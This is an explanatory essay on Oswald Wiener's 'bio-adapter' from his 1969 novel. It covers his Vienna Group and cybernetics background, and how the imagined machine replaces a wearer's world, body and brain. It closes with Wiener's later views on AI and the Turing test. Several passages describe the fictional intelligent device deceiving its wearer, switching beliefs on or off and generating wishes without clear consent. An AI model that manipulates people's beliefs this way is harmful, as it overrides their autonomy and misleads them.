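# Oswald Wiener's bio-adapter: a machine that replaces the world and then the person

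## Oswald Wiener, the Vienna Group and the novel

The bio-adapter is an imaginary machine that the Austrian writer Oswald Wiener described in an appendix to his experimental novel *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, roman* ("the improvement of central europe, a novel"), published by Rowohlt in 1969. It closes around a person, replaces everything they would otherwise see, hear and touch with its own signals, and then replaces their body piece by piece until only their consciousness is left. Wiener also called it a "happiness suit" (Glücks-Anzug) because it is meant to satisfy its wearer.

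Before he conceived the bio-adapter, Wiener (1935–2021) played the trumpet in Viennese jazz bands, belonged to the circle of experimental writers that became known as the Vienna Group (Wiener Gruppe), and managed data processing at the Austrian branch of Olivetti, the Italian maker of office machines. He also stole a library copy of the book on cybernetics by Norbert Wiener, an unrelated American mathematician who gave the field its name.

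### Jazz, poems and found text

Wiener told the artist Hans-Christian Dany, in *Science and barbarism go very well together*, that he discovered jazz at twelve in a reform school, where the boys listened to the American forces' radio under the bedcovers, using crystal receivers and earpieces stolen from phone boxes. He later studied law, African languages and mathematics without taking a degree. According to Nicola Cipani (2022), in *Zur Theorie eines », roman«*, a commentary on the novel, he once cycled to Basel for a stack of New Orleans records, which caught the attention of the writers Konrad Bayer, H. C. Artmann and Gerhard Rühm. The media theorist Nils Röller, in *Oswald's Hubble*, says he rode to Bern instead, 1,600 kilometres there and back.

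Together with the architect and poet Friedrich Achleitner, they made up the Vienna Group. Wiener, the youngest, was nineteen when he signed Artmann's 1955 manifesto against Austrian rearmament. Cipani writes that the friends had no common programme at first and came together out of sympathy and a shared taste for jazz. Nazi censorship had left almost nothing on the modern avant-gardes in Vienna's public libraries, so anyone curious about the Surrealists or Gertrude Stein had to buy the books, travel for them or search private collections. The group studied these writers mainly by experimenting with language themselves.

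In 1954 Wiener drafted a "cool manifesto" for the group's writing. Felicia Hönig's *Kunst und Kybernetik* (2008) describes it as a tribute to the trumpeter Miles Davis. Wiener never published it and the text is lost, so its contents are known only from what he and Rühm later wrote about it. As Cipani reconstructs it, "cool" meant a cold attitude to material. A writer could take any text, however banal or shocking, and rework it without sentiment. Instead of confessing, the author would play on clichés as if on a keyboard, and readers would have to supply the meaning themselves.

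The main technique was montage. The writers cut up pulp fiction, headlines, advertising slogans, dictionaries and grammars, and arranged the pieces in a form they had planned in advance. Then they let chance disturb the plan. They might phone strangers picked from the directory and build the conversations into the text. Their stage performances targeted the audience in a similar spirit. Rühm contrasted the traditional "art of expression" with an "art of impression", in which the performers use psychological tricks to produce reactions they have calculated beforehand. This comes close to treating a person as something with inputs, though nobody in the group seems to have put it that way in 1954.

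### The suspicion of language

A worry about language itself motivated the experiments, and the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein did much to strengthen it. In his early *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein treated a sentence as a picture of reality, while in the later *Philosophical Investigations* he looked for a word's meaning in how people use it. The literary scholar Roman Mikuláš, in *Oswald Wieners interdiskursive Produktionspraxis*, recounts that the group was enthusiastic about the first book and began to see its weaknesses while discussing the second in 1958. Wiener later said that Wittgenstein had made a deep but indistinct impression on him. The worry also came from Fritz Mauthner, an older critic of language who thought words useless as instruments of knowledge. Horst Kurz, who wrote a dissertation on the bio-adapter in 1992, judged that Mauthner became more important to Wiener over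 time.

Wiener's interpretation of this was more political than anything in Wittgenstein. If the meaning of a word is its use, then other people settled that meaning before the speaker was born, along with their laws, offices and manners, and anyone who thinks in words is following lines they laid down. Wiener wrote in the novel that language runs right through us and prescribes "narrow lanes" to the reality of our consciousness, perhaps preventing experiences that would otherwise be possible. He even claimed that words and their use *are* the political and social organisation.

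That last claim is much stronger than the argument for it, which shows that language steers thought but not that thought can never escape its influence. The older Wiener was hard on his younger self about this. He told Dany that he had lived "under the delusion" that something was making him who he was, that he had found this something in the existing culture, and that he had called it "language". Still, the bio-adapter depends on the suspicion that words already stand between people and the world. If they do, putting a machine there instead seems a smaller change.

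### From language to machines

In the late 1950s Wiener decided that his poems were imitations of Rühm's and that he wanted the opposite of an artist's life, which to him meant marriage, children and a respectable profession. Olivetti hired him, and he learned the principles of programming there. Austria-Forum's *Wiener, Oswald* says he ran the data-processing department from 1959 to 1967. Röller gives 1966 as the end of the job, and Hönig dates it from 1958 to 1966. By Wiener's own account, he could not stand the place after a year. He hated the obsession with money and the ever more expensive cars, and he began to write the book.

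Sources also differ a little on when he discovered cybernetics. Mikuláš says he studied the theory from 1956 and worked on its applications from 1960. Wiener himself remembered stealing Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1959 from the lending library of an American information centre in Vienna, and not entirely understanding it. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have read about the field before he got hold of its founding book. Röller adds *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy's 1956 collection, and connects it with the group's reading of Wittgenstein. The connection makes sense, because someone who has spent years asking whether language is a system of signs that follow rules will want to know about machines that only move signs by rules.

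Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener took the name from the Greek word for steersman and used it as the title of his 1948 book. Cyberneticists studied what a thing does rather than what it is made of, so they could treat a thermostat and a sweating body as two cases of the same process, holding a temperature steady.

They do it by feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to correct what it does next. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room is too cold, and the warmer room changes its next measurement. Hans-Christian von Herrmann recalls in *Einführung* that Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed feedback in 1943 as a new category for the science of behaviour. The proposal grew out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Bigelow, who were trying to build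 a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be. Hönig notes that the calculation had to account for the pilot's nervous system as well as the plane. The predictor never went into service, but the practice of modelling human and machine together continued.

Behaviourism is the doctrine that psychology should study only observable stimuli and responses. A behaviourist who investigates fear records the loud noise and the flinch, but not how the fear felt. This treats the person as a black box, a system that an observer describes only by how its outputs relate to its inputs. According to a Mediamatic review of Wiener's later book on artificial intelligence, he objected that behaviourism tries to explain human thought while ignoring the structures inside the box.

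An automaton, in the mathematical sense, is an abstract machine that changes from one state to another by fixed rules. A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one passenger through and locks it again. Because the result of a push depends on the state, a single push and its result aren't enough to describe the turnstile. The Turing machine, which became Wiener's favourite tool in later decades, adds an unlimited tape on which it can read and write signs.

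The turnstile also helps explain Wiener's objection in the novel that the black-box method allows a "state" to be understood only as a relation between input and output. This loses nothing for a turnstile, because an observer who has watched enough coins and pushes knows everything about its being locked. Wiener thought the same method missed a great deal when applied to a person, and he attacks behaviourism in much of the novel for that reason.

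The bio-adapter drew directly on a cybernetic machine called the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1946 and 1947. The homeostat works its way back to a stable condition whenever something disturbs it. Wiener told Dany that the bio-adapter grew out of two lines of thought, one about society as a homeostat and the other about how little of the world anyone's senses and concepts take in. He illustrated the first with astronomy. He thought people gave up the old Earth-centred system mainly because its calculations had become too complicated, and that it might have lasted another hundred years if Copernicus had owned a modern computer. The example is speculative, and Wiener declined to say that cybernetics tends towards conservation by its nature. But the example shows his fear in the 1960s that computers would keep a picture of the world in use long after people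 should have replaced it.

### What the bibliography shows

The novel ends with a reading list that runs from page CXCIII to page CCVI. *Oswald Wiener (geb. 1935): Die Verbesserung von Mitteleuropa, Roman (1969)*, from the Universität Freiburg, reprints the list's introductory note. In it, Wiener explains that he listed writings he referred to "expressly or tacitly", along with books that gave him only general background. He left out most books on art, fashion, architecture and music, and struck out the international classics because any educated reader would know them. He also started a list of his other sources, including shop windows, conversations, faces, pornographic photographs, coincidences and gramophone records, but gave up because there were too many.

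The list is uncertain evidence of influence, because a title on it may have been mere background and a missing title may have been too famous to mention. It includes *Asiatische Banise*, a German baroque romance by Heinrich Anselm von Zigler. The list does show that Wiener was still working in the manner of the Vienna Group, which could use a shop window as readily as a treatise. Mikuláš points out that he also credited Wittgenstein, Mauthner and the anarchist philosopher Max Stirner as a scholar would. The essay on the bio-adapter is better evidence of his technical reading. Rolf Herken, who edited Wiener's later theoretical writings, observed that by 1965 Wiener was already discussing heuristic programming, artificial neural networks and evolutionary programming.

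### The shape of the book

Wiener wrote in the evenings after work, mostly between 1962 and 1967. He told Dany that he would write a sentence and, if it did not hurt enough, look for other words until it did. He also wrote down anything he felt he should under no circumstances write down.

The novel has no continuous plot and no cast. Hönig finds a narrator of sorts in Wiener himself, who appears as Ossi, as "Metaoswald" or "Überoswald", occasionally as a woman, and sometimes not at all. The text is entirely in lower case, although German capitalizes nouns, and the pages have Roman numerals throughout. The comma in the title is also deliberate. In *Komma*, Georg Stanitzek (2017) traces how librarians and scholars keep correcting it to a full stop, which makes "roman" a subtitle. He reads the comma as introducing the form of the foreword, where many entries consist of a catchword, a comma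 and a remark. The entry for "psychology", for example, gives the inescapability of the sentence "whoever reads this is stupid".

This foreword fills pages XI to LV, about a quarter of the book. The prose later becomes more connected. An essay, "notizen zum konzept des bio-adapters" ("notes on the concept of the bio-adapter"), begins on page CXXXIV and deals with linguistics, behaviourism and cybernetics. Numbered notes follow, and then appendix A, "der bio-adapter", which begins on page CLXXV and describes the machine itself. Wiener dedicated this appendix to the artist Walter Pichler, who had built a helmet that shut out the wearer's surroundings and had a small television screen inside. An appendix C follows on page CXCI, although the Halle für Kunst, in *On « die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, novel » by Oswald Wiener* (2026), calls the bio-adapter the concluding section. Appendix C led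 one reader to write to Rowohlt that essential passages were missing and to ask how he could buy them.

The machine appears late in the book, which fits Wiener's own account of it. In a 1999 interview that Hönig quotes, he said he had always seen the book as a novel of development, and that the development was his own. He had moved from a philosophy of consciousness, to which he had been totally committed, to the reductionism of the bio-adapter chapter, the view that a mind can be reduced to mechanism. Cipani describes the same path as a move from a metaphor of language to a metaphor of the machine. In both descriptions the book leads up to the appendix, which is a reason not to read the appendix as a separate piece of science fiction.

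### Publication and translations

The magazine *manuskripte* printed a first version in instalments from 1965 to 1969. Cipani reports that Wiener finished the book after six weeks in pre-trial detention. This was presumably the detention that followed "Kunst und Revolution" ("Art and Revolution"), a 1968 event at which several artists urinated, masturbated and vomited in a lecture hall of the University of Vienna while Wiener lectured on speech and thought. If so, the usual dates of composition are slightly too early, though Alexander Höllwerth, in *mein ideal. ich schreibe für die kommenden klugscheisser*, quotes a statement that Wiener wrote the text "in the main" from 1962 to 1967, which would allow for later work. Accounts of the legal outcome conflict. Hönig writes that the court acquitted Wiener but the police harassed him anyway, while according to a press biography at basis wien,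 an archive of contemporary art, he fled a six-month sentence. He had moved to Berlin by the end of 1969 and opened a bar there.

The novel sold well for such a difficult book. Cipani counts three printings totaling 8,000 copies in 1969, then a paperback of 20,000 copies and two hardcover reissues. The paperback came out in 1972 with a photograph of Wiener holding a small hammer above the rubble of a demolished house. In 2013 the Salzburg publisher Jung und Jung reissued the novel in a new typeface, with an afterword by the literary scholar Thomas Eder.

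Hardly anyone outside the German-speaking countries knew the novel except specialists, and Cipani blames the lack of a complete translation. In 2019, Kulturverlag Kadmos in Berlin published Geoffrey Winthrop-Young's English translation of the appendix as a separate book, *the bio-adapter*. Cipani translated the whole novel into Italian as *il miglioramento della mitteleuropa, romanzo* (2021). Wiener answered Cipani's questions during the translation, but he preferred to talk about newer problems and regarded the man who had written the novel as somebody else.

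## How the bio-adapter takes over a person's world, body and mind

In appendix A, Wiener proposes the bio-adapter as a way to solve all the world's problems by getting rid of the world. People have always depended on messages from the shared natural environment, which also receives the messages they send back. Wiener thinks the environment sends and receives messages poorly, so the bio-adapter takes over both functions, for one person at a time.

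"Message" here includes the light, warmth and smell of hay that a field sends to someone crossing it, and the footsteps and shouts it receives. Wiener had prepared the idea in the numbered notes before the appendix, where, as Mikuláš quotes him, he remarks how little we realise that we border on communication and not on the world. If so, the person crossing the field deals only with what arrives from it, and a machine that sent better messages could replace it. A machine could also avoid one of the field's defects. The field is the same for everybody, so rain that suits the farmer spoils the walker's afternoon.

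In a note introducing Röller's essay, Daniel Irrgang describes the aim differently, as making the world bearable by changing the wearer. The bio-adapter first replaces the world and then starts to change the wearer, whereas a travel adapter leaves both the socket and the appliance as they are.

The bio-adapter is closer in shape to a suit than to a helmet, because it has to cover the whole body to work on the limbs later. *Oswald Wiener's reflections on the tension between dandyism, paranoia, and AI* (Dany, 2026) nevertheless calls it a seductive helmet, presumably with Walter Pichler's helmet in mind. In the earlier interview, Dany introduced the bio-adapter as a reaction to Pichler's object. The dates suggest otherwise, since Rhizome's *Style is corruption. Book replicas by TRAUMAWIEN* dates the text to 1965/66 and Mikuláš dates Pichler's "portable living room" to 1967. Wiener claimed only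 that the helmet prompted him to dedicate the text to Pichler.

### A world made for one person

The bio-adapter first encloses the person. Mikuláš compares wearing it to sitting in a glass sphere whose machinery simulates everything outside. The cultural theorist Karin Harrasser, whom he quotes, calls this a virtual reality that increases the wearer's sense of wellbeing. According to Höllwerth, the device builds this reality from the wearer's innermost wishes and gathers thorough knowledge of the wearer.

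It can only do this by feedback, in a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The wearer acts, or starts to act, and the body gives off signals, such as a tensed muscle or a faster pulse.
2. The device reads the signals and works out what the wearer is trying to do and what they need.
3. It sends back the sensations that would have followed if the action had succeeded.
4. The body reacts to those sensations, and the device uses the reaction to improve its next guess.

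In an invented example, not Wiener's own, a woman in a bio-adapter decides to take a walk after supper. Her leg muscles tighten, and the suit reads the movement before she has completed it. She stays in one place while the suit presses on the soles of her feet, tilts her sense of balance a little, and shows her a lane by a river. When she turns her head towards the water, its sound shifts from one ear to the other. On the third evening her pulse and breathing suggest that she is getting bored near the bridge, so on the fourth the suit puts a heron under it to keep her interested.

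The bio-adapter holds its wearer's satisfaction steady. If what the wearer gets falls short of what they want, the device can improve what they get. Unlike a thermostat, which cannot change its own target, it can also change what the wearer wants.

Wiener told Dany that the bio-adapter is itself intelligent and invents new needs, although he called this pure fantasy, since no such machines existed. He had also equipped it to talk to the wearer "in the manner of a benevolent older colleague". Where the situation allows, it can switch a belief on or off by talking, without acting on the nerves. He was fascinated at the time that speech, which is only vibration in the air, can produce an opinion in another person's head. He compared this part of the machine to Oscar Wilde, who could hold the attention of a circle of intelligent Londoners every evening just by talking.

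If the woman on the river lane begins to wonder why it never rains, the device can deal with her doubt in at least three ways. It can make it rain, have a trusted voice explain that the summer has been dry, or interest her in something else so that the question stops mattering to her. Only the first involves simulating a world, and it may well take the most work.

Mikuláš writes that the machine is always one step ahead of what the wearer does and thinks. He also writes that it switches off the wearer's will, or rather generates it. He moves rather quickly from the claim that the machine predicts wishes to the claim that it causes them. If a cup of coffee is ready a moment before the wearer wants it, the device may have only predicted a wish that was still the wearer's own, or it may have caused the wish, in which case the wearer only drank the coffee. The black-box method would produce the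 same record either way, so it couldn't show whether the device was serving the wearer or controlling them.

### Taking the body away

Once the device supplies every sensation, it no longer needs most of the body. The wearer continues to feel whole while the device, in Harrasser's summary, dismantles the body bit by bit and replaces limbs and organs with circuit boards.

People feel a leg through the signals it sends, and those who lose one often go on feeling it for years. The bio-adapter reads and answers the leg's signals before removing the leg, then keeps sending the signals that the leg would have sent. The order of these two stages matters because the first gives the machine time to learn what this particular person's knee feels like on a slope, which it would have to guess if it began with surgery.

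The woman in the example still feels herself taking her usual walk, though her legs are gone. Her brain sends the commands for walking, and the device intercepts them where her nerves now end. It sends back the feeling of gravel underfoot, the pull in her calves as she climbs from the river, and afterwards a pleasant tiredness. Later it removes her lungs and supplies her oxygen, but still gives her the feeling of a deep breath at the top of the hill. Then it replaces the nerves themselves, and at some point she might notice that her knee has stopped hurting.

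Mikuláš calls the shell a torture chamber that presents its mistreatment to the wearer as beautiful gifts, and finally a coffin. He objects partly because the wearer would not recognise this description.

### Taking over the brain

The device then does to the brain what it did to the leg, taking over one function at a time and giving the rest of the brain whatever that function used to supply.

In the example, the adapter might begin by replacing the part of the brain that keeps the woman upright, then her memory of the lane. After that it could replace whatever produces her thought, after supper, that a walk would be nice. At each step the remaining parts receive the same signals as before, so nothing in her can detect the change. Meanwhile, the loop between her and the machine gets shorter. At first signals went from a living leg to the machine and back, and later they went from the brain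 to the machine. Once the machine has taken over the last function, the wish for a walk and the walk itself arise in the same circuits, and no signal passes between woman and machine because they are no longer separate.

Irrgang describes this end state as a closed circuit. In his account, the bond between wearer and bio-adapter grows until the threshold between them vanishes and the device has taken control. Nobody who describes the process says exactly when this happens, and the moment is hard to find because the replacements are small.

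A review at Mediamatic ends the process earlier, when "cerebral prostheses" have gradually replaced the body and only the brain is left of the human being. The reviewer says Wiener reached the question of whether machines could take over the brain as well only in his later work on artificial intelligence. The other descriptions don't support this. In Harrasser's description, only "a consciousness" is left at the end, and in Mikuláš's, a unit in the machine's circuits is left. Höllwerth writes that the device finally liquidates the person and takes their place. The reviewer was summarizing an older book in a couple of sentences before turning to a newer one, and probably mistook a late stage of the process for the last.

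### What is left

In the closing lines of Wiener's appendix, consciousness has displaced nature and now rests in itself, immortal. The senses used to deliver objects from outside, but no outside world remains, and consciousness makes passing objects out of its own depths.

He calls this condition "servo-narziss". A servo is a motor that uses feedback to carry out a command precisely, as in power steering, and Narcissus is the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his reflection in a pool. The compound suggests a reflection that adjusts itself to whoever is looking. Commentators disagree about what the name refers to. Harrasser applies it to the consciousness that remains, while Höllwerth lists it among the names of the device. Wiener told Dany that the bio-adapter could be seen as "a kind of self-regulating narcissist", which supports Höllwerth's reading. The distinction hardly matters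 by the end of the process, because only one thing remains that the name could refer to.

A harder disagreement concerns the status of this consciousness. In Wiener's closing lines it sounds like the sovereign maker of everything it meets, but Mikuláš gives it a much humbler position. On his reading, the text counts absolute happiness as achieved when the device has completely absorbed the wearer, who then functions in its circuits as a "bio-einheit" (bio-unit) and helps to process an illusory reality. He adds that the wearer has become a *proiectum*, something that the machine-made reality projects. This reverses the first stage, in which the machine projected a world for the person.

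Both descriptions can be true, because a consciousness may experience itself as the source of its whole world and still be a component that a larger system runs. Wiener describes how this seems to the consciousness, while Mikuláš describes it from outside. It is less clear from the appendix whether the consciousness at the end is still the woman who wanted a walk.

Mikuláš connects the ending with a question Wiener asked in a later essay on Wittgenstein, "who is this solus ipse, if the world is a product of language?" *Solus ipse* means "oneself alone" and refers to the self in solipsism, the doctrine that one's own mind is the only thing that exists or that one can know to exist. Philosophers usually consider solipsism hard to refute but impossible to live by. The bio-adapter would make it livable. During the first stage, the wearer's solipsism would still be false, because a machine outside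 the wearer produces the illusion of a world. After the merger, that objection would no longer apply, because the machine would no longer be separate from the wearer.

Höllwerth asks whether the device settles the great oppositions that have tormented people, between human being and cosmos, human being and environment, mind and matter, and above all language and reality. He answers that it erases them. He argues that meaning exists only for people and between people, so any language the bio-adapter spoke after they were gone would not really be a language. The consciousness in Wiener's ending, which is alone, might dispute this strong claim.

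### What Wiener leaves out

The appendix describes what the device does in much more detail than how anyone would come to be inside it. Wiener does not explain who builds it, pays for it or repairs it. In the essay before the appendix, he calls the bio-adapter an attempt to desert history and all pictures of the world, but concedes in brackets that it is itself a product of history. People within that history would have had to build it. The device might maintain itself if it is intelligent, but it would still need electricity from outside.

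Wiener is also vague about whether the wearer consents. The name "happiness suit" suggests something a person chooses to put on, but Höllwerth's verb is *überstülpen*, to pull something over somebody, which suggests that the wearer has no choice. Wiener calls the wearer a "patient" early in the process, a word that covers both people who have booked an appointment and people who have been committed. The essay points towards the second kind. In a passage that Mikuláš quotes, cybernetics arrives "as guardianship, therapeutically". It forces correct language on someone who has lost their legal capacity after an interrogation, and brings their inputs and outputs back into line with the norm.

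Someone might agree to the simulated world without knowing about the surgery. The bio-adapter could ask for consent again before removing the first leg, but by then it would have been switching the wearer's beliefs on and off for some time, and would have partly shaped the answer.

It is also unclear whether wearers ever meet. In 2014 Wiener spoke of "billions of bioadaptors" and said that they need not bring evolution to a standstill, since one could also see the device as an experimental workshop. He did not explain whether or how the wearers would interact. If the woman in the example meets a friend on the bridge, the friend could be a simulation or another wearer whose device is in contact with hers. A real friend would bring back the problem that the bio-adapter was supposed to solve, because two people who both want to win the same game of chess cannot both succeed in a shared world.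 Their devices would have to deceive at least one of them. The simplest way to make every action succeed is to give each wearer a private world, and the appendix tends toward this arrangement.

### The voice of a prospectus

Wiener presents all this like sales literature for a technical product. He states what the device is for, explains why it is better than nature, which he presents as outdated, and describes how it works. The appendix is in lower case, like the rest of the book. According to the Complete Review's *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, roman*, the A in the heading "appendix A" is one of the novel's few capital letters. The same page quotes John Neves, who wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1969 that the tension between the book's scholarly apparatus and its unpredictable leaps held the reader's attention.

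The appendix's confident tone comes from an ending that Wiener wanted for the novel but could not write. According to Höllwerth, Thomas Eder's afterword to the 2013 edition reports that Wiener's ideal was to close the novel with a formula of two or three pages that would answer every question about thinking and understanding, completely and without contradiction. Near the end of the book, the appendix instead describes a machine that solves every problem in the world, in the tone meant for the formula but without proving its claims.

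Wiener knew how persuasive a scientific tone can be. Early in the novel he lists the charms of scientific prose, including its brevity, logical construction and wealth of facts, and remarks that "one would almost like to believe it is true". He calls such prose *rotwelsch*, the secret language of thieves and tramps.

In the appendix, Wiener breaks from his technical tone to insult human beings. He calls a person without a bio-adapter a wretchedly equipped "lump of slime", "shaken by fear of life and petrified by fear of death". In parentheses, he lists this equipment as language, logic, the power of thought, sense organs and tools.

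Wiener also habitually puts expressions in inverted commas. Mikuláš lists "everything", "things", the "outside" and "objective knowledge" among them, and thinks that the inverted commas sharpen the cynicism. They also affect the reader a little as the bio-adapter affects its wearer, because after several pages of "things", the word without them starts to look naive.

Meanwhile, Wiener's term for the person changes. Mikuláš traces this change from "human being" to "lump of slime" to "patient". By the end, Wiener writes only of the *inhalt*, or contents.

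## The case for replacing the world, and what it assumes

Wiener never argues for the bio-adapter step by step. He describes a machine and praises it, and readers have to work out what would need to be true for the machine to deserve the praise. The device seems to depend on at least four assumptions. The following list is a reconstruction, and the wording is not Wiener's:

1. The environment matters to a person only as a source of signals.
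2. Inputs, outputs and internal states describe a person completely.
3. A life goes better the more completely it satisfies the person's needs.
4. Replacing a person part by part preserves that person.

The simulated world depends mainly on the claims about signals and needs. A device that takes over someone's thinking must also reproduce that thinking accurately and preserve the person.

### Nothing but signals

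Wiener's best reason for thinking that only signals matter came from evolution. He told Dany that people have only representations of reality in their heads, which cover the tiny part of the physical world that their organs react to and that they can act on. Evolution fitted this part to what they need to stay alive. He concluded that the evolved relation to reality "is already a bioadaptor". For example, a bee sees ultraviolet markings on a flower that a person cannot see, and neither sees everything that is there. On this view, people have always had a kind of bio-adapter, and Wiener's machine would only be a newer version.

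But natural selection corrected animals' perception, since those that mistook a cliff for a meadow fell off and left fewer descendants. The bio-adapter removes this correction, because it gives a meadow to a wearer who makes the same mistake. In the same interview, Wiener said that people improve and worsen their representations, which makes sense only if there is something other than the representations to measure them against.

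Even if we know the world only through signals, we can also care about more than signals. A father waiting for his daughter to call during a storm will hear only a voice on the telephone, but he wants her to be safe. A perfect imitation of her voice wouldn't give him that, even if he never found out.

Wiener's suspicion of language causes another difficulty. He told Dany that a spoken word conveys no content, and that the listener's mind has to produce it by a very complicated operation. He had already joked about this in the novel, in a passage Mikuláš quotes. There he mocks the idea that a word's meaning is its use, asks what a computer's central unit learns from the use of language, and answers that it learns no meaning at all. If listeners have to produce the content themselves, the bio-adapter can't just send the right signals. It has to know what its particular wearer will make of them,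 because the same sentence may reassure one wearer and frighten another.

### The doctrine the novel attacks

Cybernetics seemed to offer a way to get that knowledge. In the essay before the appendix, Wiener says it offers a "well-founded hope" of freeing human beings from their struggle with the environment. Computers would soon take over part of that struggle, and to some extent already had. Eventually cybernetics would run research and knowledge by itself. This is more or less the programme of the bio-adapter, yet Wiener spends much of the essay attacking the science behind it.

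In a chapter called "kybernetik für alle" ("cybernetics for everyone"), Wiener calls cybernetics the "fulfilment of behaviourism" and complains that its black-box method treats an organism as a mere converter of impulses.

This is only partly fair. Norbert Wiener and his colleagues used feedback to explain purpose, which strict behaviourists had wanted to remove from psychology. Oswald Wiener also used "behaviourism" very broadly. According to Horst Kurz, whom Mikuláš cites, Oswald Wiener included pragmatism, positivism and every current of Marxism, because he found it hard to draw "relevant distinctions" between them.

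Wiener's complaint about linguistics is more exact. A linguist who treats language as a tool can describe how someone asks for the salt and gets it, without considering what went on in either person's head. He thought this left out what was essential to human language. He also objected that linguists artificially separated language from the language they used to talk about it, and so had to leave every question about language and consciousness to medicine, psychology or "philosophy", a word he put in pointed brackets.

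The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to admit only statements that logic or observation could settle, had dismissed many traditional questions as pseudo-problems, or meaningless sentences that look like questions. Wiener wrote that science had suppressed the question of consciousness in this way, and could do so because it alone held the legal titles. He asked whether the scientific method finds reality or produces it. For example, a psychologist who records only what can be counted will describe a person as having only countable traits.

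The machine in the appendix therefore rests on a doctrine Wiener has just attacked. If a black-box description misses what matters about people, a device that works from one will miss it too, and will satisfy a set of reactions instead of a person. Wiener doesn't seem to have expected cybernetics to do better. Höllwerth reports Thomas Eder's view that cybernetics offered Wiener little prospect of ever rebuilding human thought. Mikuláš reads Wiener as arguing in the essay that algorithms could never produce higher intelligence, and Wiener wrote that success would lead to a "collapse of communication".

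The easiest way to reconcile the essay with the appendix is to read the appendix as a conditional: if people are what behaviourists take them to be, putting them in the bio-adapter is the kindest thing anyone could do for them. Critics disagree about how seriously Wiener meant the proposal.

The bio-adapter might not need a complete description of a complicated person if it can make the person simpler. Once it controls which wishes arise and how the world responds to them, the wearer might become predictable enough for a simple description to be accurate. The machine would have changed the person to fit the description, as Wiener suspected scientists of doing with reality.

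The early stages may not even require understanding the wearer. Wiener conceded to Dany that weather forecasts had become much better, although the simulations combine incompatible levels of calculation by "creative accounting" and physicists cannot explain why they work. A bio-adapter could predict its wearer in the same way, at least while the wearer still did the thinking.

### Watching oneself think

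In later decades Wiener tried to describe what the black-box method had missed, mainly through introspection, the disciplined observation of one's own thinking. Röller quotes a record Wiener made while falling asleep. He is thinking about leaving some books behind when he notices that something is being cut, and that he is the one cutting it. He can feel himself press down and pull the instrument towards him, though he isn't certain which hand he is using, and he is no longer thinking about the books.

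An observer in the room would have recorded a man lying in bed. Wiener and the researchers around him assumed that a mental image is a programmed sequence that guides the movement of signs, rather than a still picture. The cutting fits this assumption well, since he felt the movement before he knew what the scene was.

In a late statement on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought*, a volume about his work, Wiener says he aims at "contrasting" introspection and automata theory, the mathematics of machines. He did not want to merge the two. He would take a relationship he had noticed in his own thinking and ask how well a formal system could reproduce it and what the formal version left out.

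According to the Mediamatic review, Wiener pictured consciousness as a screen on which symbols appear one after another while machinery behind it does most of the processing. In this model, each symbol gives access to a structure behind the screen. He thought AI programs failed because they had only "flat" symbols, with no such structures behind them.

Someone can memorise the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 as a list, or notice that they are squares and keep only the rule, which can reproduce the list and continue it. Wiener called this second achievement folding. It compresses a chain of symbols into a small Turing machine that produces the chain, and he considered it the core of creativity. But he could not explain how anyone notices the likeness between the numbers, which is the part that most needs explaining. The noticing happens outside awareness, and introspection reveals only a signal that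 amounts to "similar".

Wiener thought the intelligence in AI programs was in the programmer's head. The organisers of a 2009 symposium on his work, which Mikuláš mentions, advertised it with the word "intelligenz-attrappen", or dummy intelligences. In 2014 Wiener gave Dany the example of harmonic vibration, such as the swing of a spring. A person who understands it can write it as a formula and derive the rest. A computer, he said, gets the same result by generating and testing a vast number of candidates, and so replaces intelligence with "the management of exceptions". Programs can now write out derivations too, so the contrast has to rest on how they work rather than what they produce.

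Wiener distrusted output as a test. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to Halle für Kunst's exhibition text *A.rtificial I.ntrospection O* (2026), Wiener objected that the test is behaviourist because it measures how plausible the replies are and leaves out imagination, emotion, perception and an understanding of the world.

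Shannon and McCarthy had raised a related objection in *Automata Studies*, which Wiener read early on. They argued that a machine could pass the Turing test with a large enough dictionary of ready-made answers, and nobody would want to say it was thinking. Łupkowski (2025), in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, groups this objection with similar arguments by the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. He defends the test by reconstructing Turing's original rules, and argues that the critics are attacking a particular interpretation of it.

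A behaviourist could also reply that people have access to each other's understanding only through what they say and do, and that Wiener's records of his inner life are only more sentences. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, have a stronger reply. They can agree with Wiener that the dictionary machine doesn't think, because the wrong things happen inside it, and then ask what a machine would lack if the right things happened inside it.

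Wiener thought that a machine reproducing a person's processes would lack nothing. He regarded human beings as finite automata and saw no fundamental obstacle to reproducing their processes in other hardware. If someone showed him a machine that visibly used the processes he found in himself, he wrote, he would "simply learn to live with the view that it thinks as I do". This brings him much closer to functionalism than his attacks on behaviourism suggest. He came to accept that internal states could describe a person, as long as they were the states that actually produced behaviour and not summaries of input and output.

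That helps the bio-adapter, but his later theory also creates a problem for it. In a 1990 text that Mikuláš quotes, Wiener objected to an algorithm being determined as a closed system. He accepted that it was fully determined, since an organism is too. The bio-adapter ends as a closed system, with a consciousness that meets only what it has made. By Wiener's later standard, the wearer might have stopped thinking some time before the end.

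### A life with every need met

The best-known idea resembling the happiness suit is a thought experiment in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate the brains of people floating in a tank to give them any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, these people come out for a few hours to choose their next two years of experiences from a library. While they are in the tank, they believe that everything is really happening. Nozick probably did not know Wiener's novel, which had no English translation.

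Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not only to feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, a life can lack something even when it completely satisfies the person living it.

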